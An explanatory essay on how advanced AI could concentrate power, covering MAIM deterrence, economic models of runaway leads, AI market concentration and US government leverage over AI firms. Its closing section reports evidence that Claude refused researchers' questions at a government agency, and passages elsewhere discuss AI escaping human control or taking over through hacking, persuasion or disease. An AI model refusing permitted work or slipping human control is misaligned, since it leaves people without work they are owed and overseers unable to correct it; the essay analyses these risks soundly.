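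Sabotage may also do too little damage to stop the leader. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but the leader may have copies of the model's weights elsewhere. Pimpale thinks sabotage works only if it comes early, because a leader with a large lead has already trained its most capable AIs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM will rest entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that it would take years to protect data centres against attack. This is a reasonable answer for the near future, but it implies that MAIM would be temporary.

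Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They think policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might take such a risk again if its rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

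*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a 2025 paper, assumes that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. It predicts that if progress is predictable, or if rivals can see what the leader is doing, they will at some point realise that waiting means total defeat. They will then probably attack the leader's research programme and start a major war. If rivals can't see defeat coming, either the leader gains a decisive advantage or its AI escapes human control. Rivals therefore need to see the leader's progress to deter a bid for dominance, but seeing it also lets them judge when to start a war.

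The prediction depends on the paper's premise that access to AI overwhelmingly determines who prevails. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, a state that falls behind in AI doesn't face total defeat and has much less reason to attack. Sabotage is therefore most likely when deterrence is failing or leaders think it is. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume edited at RAND and Perry World House, stresses that what leaders believe can matter more than what the technology can do, so a government might start a war to prevent a first strike that would never have worked.

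Some of MAIM's critics would rather make attacks pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people.) Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience would probably make war less likely, but it would also protect a leader that really was trying to dominate everyone else. Other states would then depend more on their nuclear weapons and the leader's restraint.

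### From software to power

An AI may design a new weapon in an afternoon, but somebody still has to build the factory, make and test the weapon, and train people or robots to use it. Fearon notes that each stage involves thousands of small decisions by organisations that want different things. Armed forces also have to rewrite their plans, and they are slowest to change where a mistake would be disastrous.

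If AI speeds up only some stages of a weapons project, the other stages limit how much time it saves. Suppose a weapon needs two years of design, four years of construction and production, and two years of testing and training. If AI makes the design work a hundred times faster, the project takes just over six years instead of eight. If AI also halves the time for the other stages, it takes about three. So an enormous lead in software might give a state a lead of two to five years in weapons, depending mostly on how much AI speeds up the stages after design.

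The leader also depends on its suppliers, who may be unable to deliver even if they are willing to sell. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. A war over the island could leave the leader with too few chips to run its AI. The leader could build its own chip factories, but these need specialised machines from other countries, and it would have to start building them years before the war.

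Some kinds of power need much less new equipment. Cyberattacks and campaigns to persuade voters or officials use computers that already exist. An AI could earn money by trading or selling its services, then hire existing factories. Fearon himself says solving a computational problem can lead almost immediately to a new drug or vaccine, which suggests the delay for a biological weapon might be short too. Physical limits are therefore a better argument against a sudden conquest by armies of new machines than against a takeover through hacking, persuasion or disease.

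Delays alone don't stop a leader, because it can wait for the factories to be finished if nobody ever copies its AI or interferes. A six-year delay matters because, in that time, rivals can build countermeasures, a supplier can change its terms, or voters can replace the government. Even a leader that fully succeeds in building weapons may not gain political control, and Winter-Levy cites the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan as examples.

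### Restraint

A leader that could dominate the world may decide not to. Winter-Levy says American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union during their nuclear monopoly because they did not want another war or to look like the aggressor, and thought the public would not tolerate an attack. It is doubtful that an attack would have given them lasting control, but they had to resist pressure to use the bomb. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, famous for his pacifism, advocated preventive strikes.

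Restraint can stop a leader only if it lasts as long as the advantage does. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* considers it implausible that several groups would hold a decisive advantage at different times without any of them using it to entrench their influence. If each holder has an 80 percent chance of declining to use it, the chance that five in a row decline is about 33 percent. The same reasoning applies within a single democracy, because a president who declines to use a decisive advantage passes it to the next president. It applies less well if refusing becomes a habit or a law, because the decisions are then no longer independent.

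The essay's author guesses that the leading project has a two-in-three chance of trying for a unipolar outcome, and that only a quarter of such attempts would avoid an existential catastrophe. This gives a 17 percent chance of a unipolar outcome without a catastrophe, against 25 percent for a multipolar one and 58 percent for catastrophe. The chance that one actor ends up in control could be higher than 17 percent, because the author counts every AI takeover as a catastrophe, and a takeover by a single AI would also be unipolar. If all the catastrophes were of that kind, the chance of a unipolar outcome would be 75 percent. The inputs are personal guesses, but they show how much a forecast of unipolar outcomes can depend on whether it includes takeovers by a single AI.

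A leader might also use its advantage only to enforce a limit on others, such as a ban on building a comparable AI, and otherwise leave them alone. Other countries could keep their own laws, taxes and elections. This would still usually be a unipolar outcome, because they would be forbidden to acquire the means to resist. If the leader can maintain the ban indefinitely, it can also add other rules, and nobody will be able to refuse. Bostrom allowed for this unobtrusive kind of singleton.

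A limit could stop the leader if it binds the leader too and other states can enforce it. In one of the essay's multipolar stories, MAIM keeps the leading states at a similar level until they sign a treaty, and AIs whose compliance everyone can verify then prevent any state from taking over the others. In another, a state gains a decisive advantage and gives it up, using its AI to give all humans a roughly equal say in the future. The state has really given up its power only if it can't take it back. If it keeps the only copy of the AI that guarantees everyone's equal say, the arrangement is unipolar for as long as the state can change its mind.

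## How can progress shared by many actors end with one dominant firm or economy?

Even if many AI projects stay close together, one firm or one economy may come to dominate the rest. Competitors can run out of money or sell themselves to a rival. A country that starts out somewhat richer can invest more each year until the others can't catch up. Neither process requires an attack or theft, so nuclear weapons and good security do little to prevent them.

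### From many companies to a few

Developing a leading AI model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the company with the most customers has the lowest development cost per customer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that keeping a model competitive costs $10 billion a year, and that each customer pays $50 a year more than they cost to serve. A company then needs 200 million customers to break even. If there are 500 million customers in the world, at most two companies can break even, and only one can if the cost of staying competitive rises to $25 billion.

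Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) examines the market for foundation models, large general-purpose models such as GPT-4. It finds significant economies of scale, as in the example, and economies of scope, which arise when one product serves many purposes. A company that has trained a model to write software can also sell it to translators and lawyers at little extra cost. The published version (2025) discusses whether the market could become a natural monopoly, where one firm could supply everybody more cheaply than several could.

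One of the two main risks the paper describes is that the market might tip, so that a small advantage attracts customers who make the advantage bigger. User data could have this effect if a company learns from its users' requests, because more users would improve its model and a better model would attract more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates this loop at different strengths to find where competition among several firms turns into a winner-takes-all monopoly. The result depends on how much a company learns from its users and how soon that knowledge becomes worthless, and both may vary a lot between products.

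The other worry is vertical integration. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* reports that AI firms will have growing incentives to merge with providers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products. A company that owns data centres could serve its own models first when chips are scarce, and one that makes phones could install its own assistant on all of them. A rival with an equally good model might then be unable to run it at scale or reach customers.

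Market power may also lie outside the AI companies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, argues that the chain's structure determines where market power can lie. For example, ten AI companies could compete fiercely and all still have to pay whatever a single chip maker charged. The paper also cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, since a firm can win a large share by being efficient. An AI company with 90 percent of the market might have little freedom to raise prices if its customers could quickly switch to a competitor.

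### First place keeps changing hands

So far the leading companies have competed hard. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, an online summary of the paper, cites two facts from it as evidence against consolidation: prices behave roughly as in Bertrand competition, and one newcomer reached the top in 17 months. In Bertrand competition, firms with nearly identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving a customer. Customers benefit, but the firms have little left to pay for developing the next model. Competition can therefore coexist with consolidation for a while, and may speed it up by driving out companies without rich backers.

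Epoch AI has measured how long each model stays on top of its combined benchmark index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then until June 2026 first place changed hands 17 times. The leaders since GPT-4 have held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and none has held it for 100 days.

This count exaggerates the turnover among companies, because a company's new model often replaces its own earlier one as leader. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and OpenAI's o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI led for more than six months. In 2025 it led again from June to November with three successive models. Epoch also counts any improvement in the score as a change of leader, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5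 Pro scored 161.3, with uncertainty of several points on each, so it is hard to tell which was better.

On Epoch's scores, only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have held first place since June 2025. The lead has changed hands quickly, so none of the three has stayed ahead for long with its released models. This turnover isn't evidence that a fourth company could join them, because the three could keep trading first place every few weeks for years while the cost of competing rises beyond what anyone else can afford.

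The turnover may help explain why so few companies compete at the top. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that models that run on a personal computer trail the best by a year or less, so a company would struggle to keep a market advantage without improving its models. The best open models are only months behind. A model therefore loses much of its commercial value soon after release, and its developer has to pay for another one. This protects customers from a company that stops improving, but does little to protect them from a shrinking number of companies.

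### Why a monopolist does not rule the world

If one company sold all the world's AI, it could probably charge high prices and decide who got access. But it would still operate in countries that could tax it, regulate it, break it up or send its directors to prison. As long as it obeyed their courts, it couldn't overrule everyone else, so its monopoly wouldn't make the outcome unipolar.

A leading company could still have considerable power over other people. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal thinks technology companies are becoming comparable to countries in some respects. He says they could cut weaker states off from computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. The leading companies also understand their technology better than the officials who regulate them. American companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, while the US government spent roughly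 $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

Strong states are harder to coerce. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Segal sees this as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other firms. But American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran at the time, so each side depended on the other. Segal writes that there is little question that the Communist Party controls China's technology companies.

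Korinek and Vipra warn that as AI becomes more transformative, market concentration could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. But to control the world, a company would have to be able to resist its own government as well as its competitors, and high profits alone don't give it that ability.

A country can dominate the industry without having a dominant company. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. The American share would have been the same no matter how often the lead passed from one American company to another. A model of whole economies can therefore show dominance that a count of leading companies would not.

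### A lead that feeds on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models competition between two blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter strategically. Each bloc can be a country or an alliance and can contain any number of AI companies, so a takeoff that is global by project could still give one bloc an economic lead.

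The model assumes that AI can do any work a human can do. It tracks the gaps between the blocs in technology (*x*), deployment (*z*, how much AI labour the economy actually uses) and hardware (*h*, the capacity to run AI). Gaps are written with the symbol Δ and measured in natural logarithms, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

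The gap in income per person, Δy, also depends on κ, the amount of ordinary capital per person:

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz).

Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Suppose the leader is 50 percent ahead of the follower in both technology and deployment. If both blocs still have the same amount of capital, the leader's income is about 1.76 times the follower's. If investment adjusts quickly and capital costs the same in both blocs, the leader builds more factories and its income rises to 2.25 times the follower's.

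Three equations describe how the gaps change:

dΔx/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range tried |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λx | How a technology gap changes by itself: it shrinks if λx is negative and widens if λx is positive | −0.30 to 0.50 |
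| λz | How fast a deployment gap shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology improves through use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a lack of hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |

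In the first equation, a technology gap grows when the leader learns from using AI more widely, and shrinks when ideas reach the follower. With λx at −0.14 and no other effects, the gap halves in about five years. In the second equation, better technology makes it worth using more AI, but the last term slows deployment when hardware can't keep up. In the third, a richer leader can afford more data centres.

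The loop between technology and deployment is easiest to follow when hardware is plentiful and the head start is over. If the leader keeps a deployment gap of 1, the technology gap settles at the size where learning balances the spread of ideas, which is β divided by the size of λx. In the same way, a technology gap of 1 supports a deployment gap of ρ divided by the size of λz. One trip around the loop multiplies a gap by βρ/(λxλz). If both λx and λz are negative, the gaps therefore grow when

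βρ > λxλz.

RAND calls this the development flywheel. In its illustrative case, β and ρ are both 0.9, while λx and λz are both −0.2. The left side of the condition is then 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so it holds by a wide margin, even though ideas spread quickly to the follower. With enough hardware, the logarithmic gaps would double about once a year.

But the leader in this example soon wants to use more AI than its hardware allows. If capital adjusts quickly, what matters then is whether the leader's extra income buys hardware fast enough, and the gaps grow if

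βμ > λx(λh + μ).

With the example's other values (μ = 0.1 and λh = −0.2), the two sides are 0.09 and 0.02. The gaps still grow, but they now take about four and a half years to double. RAND calls this second loop hardware reinvestment.

A hardware shortage can also stop a flywheel altogether. In another illustrative case, a "stable gap" with moderate feedback, βρ is 0.08 and λxλz is 0.0225, so the leader's advantage would keep growing if it had plenty of hardware. With a hardware shortage, βμ is 0.01, which is below the 0.015 on the right side of the second condition, so the gaps shrink. In such an economy, a sudden fall in the cost of data centres could turn an ordinary lead into a decisive one, even without new discoveries about AI.

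### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges, with every value in a range equally likely. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before it faded, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly. Each of the eight combinations got 500 runs. The table shows the percentage of runs with each result at year 20.

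| Head start | Investment | Gaps converge | Gaps diverge, but less than 100-fold | Leader at least 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
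| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

About 20 percent of runs converge regardless of the head start, and 39 to 62 percent end with the leader at least 100 times richer than the follower. To become 100 times richer from an equal start, the leader's economy must grow about 26 percentage points faster every year for twenty years. If the leader then spends a tenth of its income on hardware, that is ten times the follower's entire income.

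A longer head start makes extreme results more common, partly because some of these head starts are very large. At the average strength, a 24-month head start adds a gap of 1 in technology and another 1 in deployment before any feedback. With fast investment and enough hardware, that already makes the leader about seven times richer, so it is not very surprising that many such leaders reach a hundredfold gap.

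RAND also counts the runs in the middle group as decisive economic advantages because the gaps are growing. But after twenty years, the leader is on average only about 30 percent richer. That is a comfortable lead, but few people would call it dominance, and twenty years leaves ample time for events the model excludes. The share of runs with extreme results is therefore more informative than the share that diverge, which is roughly 80 percent.

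Even a hundredfold gap doesn't mean the leader rules the follower. Sytsma writes that a decisive economic advantage is "not a claim about coercive dominance" and leaves open whether it would lead to political or military control. A much poorer state with nuclear weapons might still refuse the leader's orders. The model also leaves out alliances and most trade between the blocs, and it treats the strength of each feedback as constant. If catching up became easier the further a follower fell behind, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead level off at a large but finite size.

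### Is an intelligence explosion necessary?

Sytsma finds that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. He counts a run as containing an intelligence explosion if λx is positive, which means that a technology gap widens by itself. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx and 82 did not. Hardware reinvestment drove 80 of those 82, and the development flywheel drove the other two.

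These numbers depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx. Since λx was equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50, it must have been positive in about 62.5 percent of the 4,000 runs, or some 2,500. A positive λx always makes the gaps diverge in this model, so most runs would have diverged whatever values the other quantities took.

| | Expected number of runs | Reached a hundredfold gap | Share |
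|---|---|---|---|
| Technology gap widens by itself | about 2,500 | 1,942 | about 78 percent |
| Technology gap does not widen by itself | about 1,500 | 82 | about 5 percent |

Someone who thinks a technology gap has only a one-in-five chance of widening by itself can reweight these shares accordingly. The chance of a hundredfold gap is then about 20 percent, instead of the 51 percent in the simulations. This correction is rough, because the 78 percent depends on how large the positive values of λx are. But it shows that the model is a poor guide to the likelihood of extreme dominance unless one already has a view about λx.

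The upper limit for λx also rests on an assumption about who has the most advanced AI. Sytsma starts from an estimate that progress in AI software currently amounts to about 1.4 a year in logarithmic terms. He supposes that automating AI research makes this progress four times faster, that half of it matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up lasts as a gap between the blocs. This gives

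0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

which he rounds down to 0.5. The calculation supposes that only the leader has automated its AI research. If both blocs had done so, they might both have an intelligence explosion without any gap that widened by itself.

RAND's "intelligence explosion" is therefore already a move towards local growth, at least between the blocs. The 1,942 runs show that a concentrated explosion often leads to economic dominance, as most people would expect. Only the other 82 runs are evidence on whether extreme dominance can happen without such an explosion. They support Sytsma's claim that it can, but they make up only about 5 percent of the relevant runs, which suggests that it needs an unusual combination of strong feedbacks.

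Even in those 82 runs, the technology gap grows. The follower's copying alone would shrink it, but the leader keeps learning from the AI it uses. Without this learning (β = 0), both loops stop and every gap eventually closes. An economy's lead may begin with better use of AI or more data centres, but in this model the economy can't become ever more dominant without also gaining a technological lead.

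### Slowing a leader that is already five times richer

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could prevent the extreme results. He took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and reran them with some values changed from the moment the leader first became five times richer. One package of changes, "full-stack denial", represents restrictions on the leader's chips and data centres. Its medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, makes hardware shortages 40 percent more restrictive, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. The other, "ecosystem containment", represents standards and purchasing rules that keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each package kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

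| Intervention | Technology gap widens by itself | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

When denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, even the strong version delayed the gap by an average of only 1.3 years in the first group, compared with 6.9 years in the second. If the follower started soon enough, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme results in the first group.

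The interventions did poorly in the first group largely because they were small. Positive values of λx range up to 0.5, and even the strong version of denial subtracts only 0.06. That is enough to turn about one in eight of the positive draws negative, and in the rest the gap keeps widening by itself. The experiment therefore shows that modest restrictions wouldn't stop a strong intelligence explosion, but a policy that really spread the leader's discoveries to the follower might do much better. The results for the second group are more encouraging, though they come from only about 80 runs.

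It is also unclear how the follower could carry out full-stack denial. By the time it acts, it has only a fifth of the leader's income, yet it has to restrict the leader's supply of chips and data centres. Denial is plausible only if the follower or its allies control something the leader can't do without, such as the specialised machines that make advanced chips.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) explores whether faster and faster growth alone could give one country almost all of the world's output, and with it a decisive strategic advantage. The country would not need to attack anyone or break international rules. Davidson calls the piece speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

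If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the richer one stays ahead by the same proportion forever. Davidson expects AI to change this, because an economy that can turn output into AI workers and robots can use those workers to produce more output. Growth may then speed up as the economy gets bigger. In his simplest example, an economy that starts with output *Y*₀ has, after time *t*, the output

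Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where *k* is the same for everyone. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. The formula reaches infinity at a definite time, which no real economy can do, but it shows how a moderate lead could become overwhelming before growth hits its limits. Suppose two economies start with 60 and 40 percent of the world's output and have nothing to do with each other:

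| Part of the larger economy's time to infinity | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60 percent |
| Half | 120 | 60 | 67 percent |
| 90 percent | 600 | 100 | 86 percent |
| 99 percent | 6,000 | 118 | 98 percent |

Both economies in this example get the same AI at the same moment, so the argument doesn't depend on an initial lead in AI, as most of RAND's extreme runs do. The larger economy wins because it was already larger when growth began to accelerate. In principle, then, a global takeoff could end with one economy producing nearly everything.

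Davidson first considers how trade makes it hard for one country to outgrow the rest. The United States has about 25 percent of the world's output. If it tried to grow alone while everyone else traded, the others would form an economy three times as large and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of the world's output before it can leave the rest behind. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share by leading in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise could take the American share to about 70 percent. But Britain started very small and by most estimates never produced much more than a tenth of the world's output, so its example shows that a leader's share can rise a lot but gives less reason to expect it to pass half. The United States and its allies together already produce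 more than half of the world's output.

No country makes everything it needs. A leader that suddenly stopped trading would have to work out for itself how to make goods it had imported, such as the machines that the Dutch company ASML sells to chip factories. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. If output later doubled every year, the leader would recover in less than two years. It could avoid most of the loss by reducing trade gradually. It might also threaten to stop trading in order to get terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

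Davidson worries most about the spread of technology, because followers can copy what the leader had to discover. If all ideas spread immediately, each country's growth rate would depend on the whole world's output instead of its own. The economies in the table would then grow equally fast and keep their shares of 60 and 40 percent. The leader can therefore outgrow the world only if it keeps much of its technology to itself, even if everyone started with the same AI.

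That would be hard for a country with many competing companies. Davidson points out that AI workers are most useful in combination with factories, machines, raw materials and human hands, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to a German manufacturer, for instance, and their AI would then show German workers how to build better robots in Germany. Those robots would build their successors there too. The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would then lose a lot of money and might lose their customers to Chinese rivals.

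Who owns the factories may matter more than where they are. European investors built and owned many of the railways in nineteenth-century India and Africa, and much of the profit went to Europe. Davidson asks whether American companies could buy up most of the world's physical capital over time, or instruct their AI not to help foreigners copy anything. But if AI companies compete strongly, a German firm that uses their AI may keep most of the gains. A country with several AI companies at the same level may therefore find it harder to outgrow the rest of the world than a country with one.

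A LessWrong commenter replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that technology will leak much less once AI does the research, because neither employees nor human spies would have access to the important secrets. They think even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and the rest of the world neither attacked it nor imposed a very strict embargo. This may well be right about leaks through people, but it does less to answer Davidson's point about products, since a buyer can still take a robot apart. It also goes back to assuming a large head start, so it supports dominance after a local takeoff more than after a shared one.

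Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. American voters might object to making themselves and friendly democracies poorer for the sake of dominance. He thinks the most likely case is a group of allies extending today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another possibility is that a small group seizes power in the leading country and uses obedient AI to control what its companies sell.

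Allies might hesitate to band together and outgrow everyone else if they foresee that some of them could later do the same to the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom join together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. A shared ideology could hold the group together, and within a single country the government could stop one part of the economy from abandoning the rest.

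### Making an economic lead permanent

An economic lead might shrink when the leader reaches the limits of technology and others catch up. A leading country could prevent this by capturing the sun's energy in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches Earth, and rivals could copy the leader's technology but not the energy it had already taken. If countries took shares in proportion to their economies, one with 90 percent of the world's output would keep roughly that share, even after everyone had the same technology. If the first to arrive could take everything, a country with 60 percent might end up with nearly all of it. Davidson considers such a race plausible but leaves the question open.

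He deliberately leaves military responses out of his argument. Rivals that expected to be outgrown for good might start a preventive war, and they could see the danger years in advance in ordinary economic statistics.

### Could one company do it?

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, which he finds unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might gain one by being the first to automate its own research, then buying most of the available chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. With that monopoly, it would control nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, adjusted for quality.

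The company would still need factories, robots and power stations, because intellectual labour alone doesn't produce most goods. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival catches up. Its capital would have to double every month to pass $400 trillion in that time, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI reached human level. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

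Davidson later added that he now finds the fast version more plausible, because the company would be using the much better AI available after a software intelligence explosion. A company also has advantages over a country, since it can coordinate more easily and refuse any sale that would help others copy its technology.

But the company would have to build most of the world's industry on land that belongs to states, while its own government watched. That government would have strong national security reasons to step in, since factories that can make robots can also make weapons. Davidson's company therefore has to lobby officials, fight antitrust cases and make the government depend on its services within the nine months.

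## How could a government take control of AI that several companies built?

A government can take control of the AI companies on its territory without building better AI than theirs. It can use its courts, and it can send police and tax inspectors to the companies' offices and data centres. If the US government did this, it would control all American AI, but that by itself wouldn't make the world unipolar. China's government might have done the same with Chinese AI, and neither government might be able to overrule the other.

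A government can take control by degrees. The table starts with the mildest form.

| Form of control | What the government gains | Main powers in the United States | What differs in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Promises | None needed | Companies have less protection if they refuse |
| Compulsory access | First claim on a company's services | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Broader duties to assist the state |
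| Contracts and licences | A say in how companies build or sell AI | Procurement law and export controls, but no licence for advanced AI | Public AI services need a security assessment |
| Single state project | One chain of command over researchers, chips and models | Contracts that the companies accept, or a new law | The Communist Party can press companies to merge |
| Nationalisation | Ownership | An act of Congress, with compensation | Courts are unlikely to stop it |

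### Promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor what their most advanced models can do, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in outside auditors, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system.

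Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. It may give auditors and board members more influence over the companies, but it gives the government no control over any model.

Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a task force, not a research laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes, and it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter includes finding ways to improve the federal response to AI incidents under existing authorities. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade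 Commission, which can investigate companies, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. These officials already had power over AI companies, and the task force lets them coordinate how they use it.

A company's promise is less voluntary if refusing would hurt the company. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that the administration imposed export controls on a leading AI company earlier in 2026, and that Michael said it would probably do so again to a company that did not "cooperate". Export controls can cut a company off from foreign customers. They can also restrict its research, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can legally count as an export.

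Chinese officials can apply this kind of pressure with fewer legal obstacles. In 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the financial company Ant Group, criticised regulators in a speech. Less than two weeks later, they stopped the company from selling shares to the public.

### Compulsory access

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to fulfil them before other orders. It covers services as well as goods, so it might let the Pentagon use an AI company's models ahead of other customers when chips are scarce. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically.

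It is less clear whether the act could force a company to supply a model without its usual restrictions. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't normally supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms. An AI company could argue that it has never sold an unrestricted model. The Pentagon could reply that it wants the same model with a few instructions removed, and a court would probably have to decide.

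The government can also use the Defense Production Act to gather information. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to require companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Chinese law gives the state broader powers on paper. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition private property. Companies also have less chance of resisting in court, because Chinese courts don't hear cases about acts of state in defence or foreign affairs, and judges answer to the Party.

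### Contracts and licences

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested how much control a government can gain as a customer. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on a later court opinion, reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused, and in March he declared Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

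Hegseth used two procurement laws, with different results in court. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that Hegseth had used this law unlawfully and blocked that designation. The second law covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one.

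The appeals judges didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions. They held that the second law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that such a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths.

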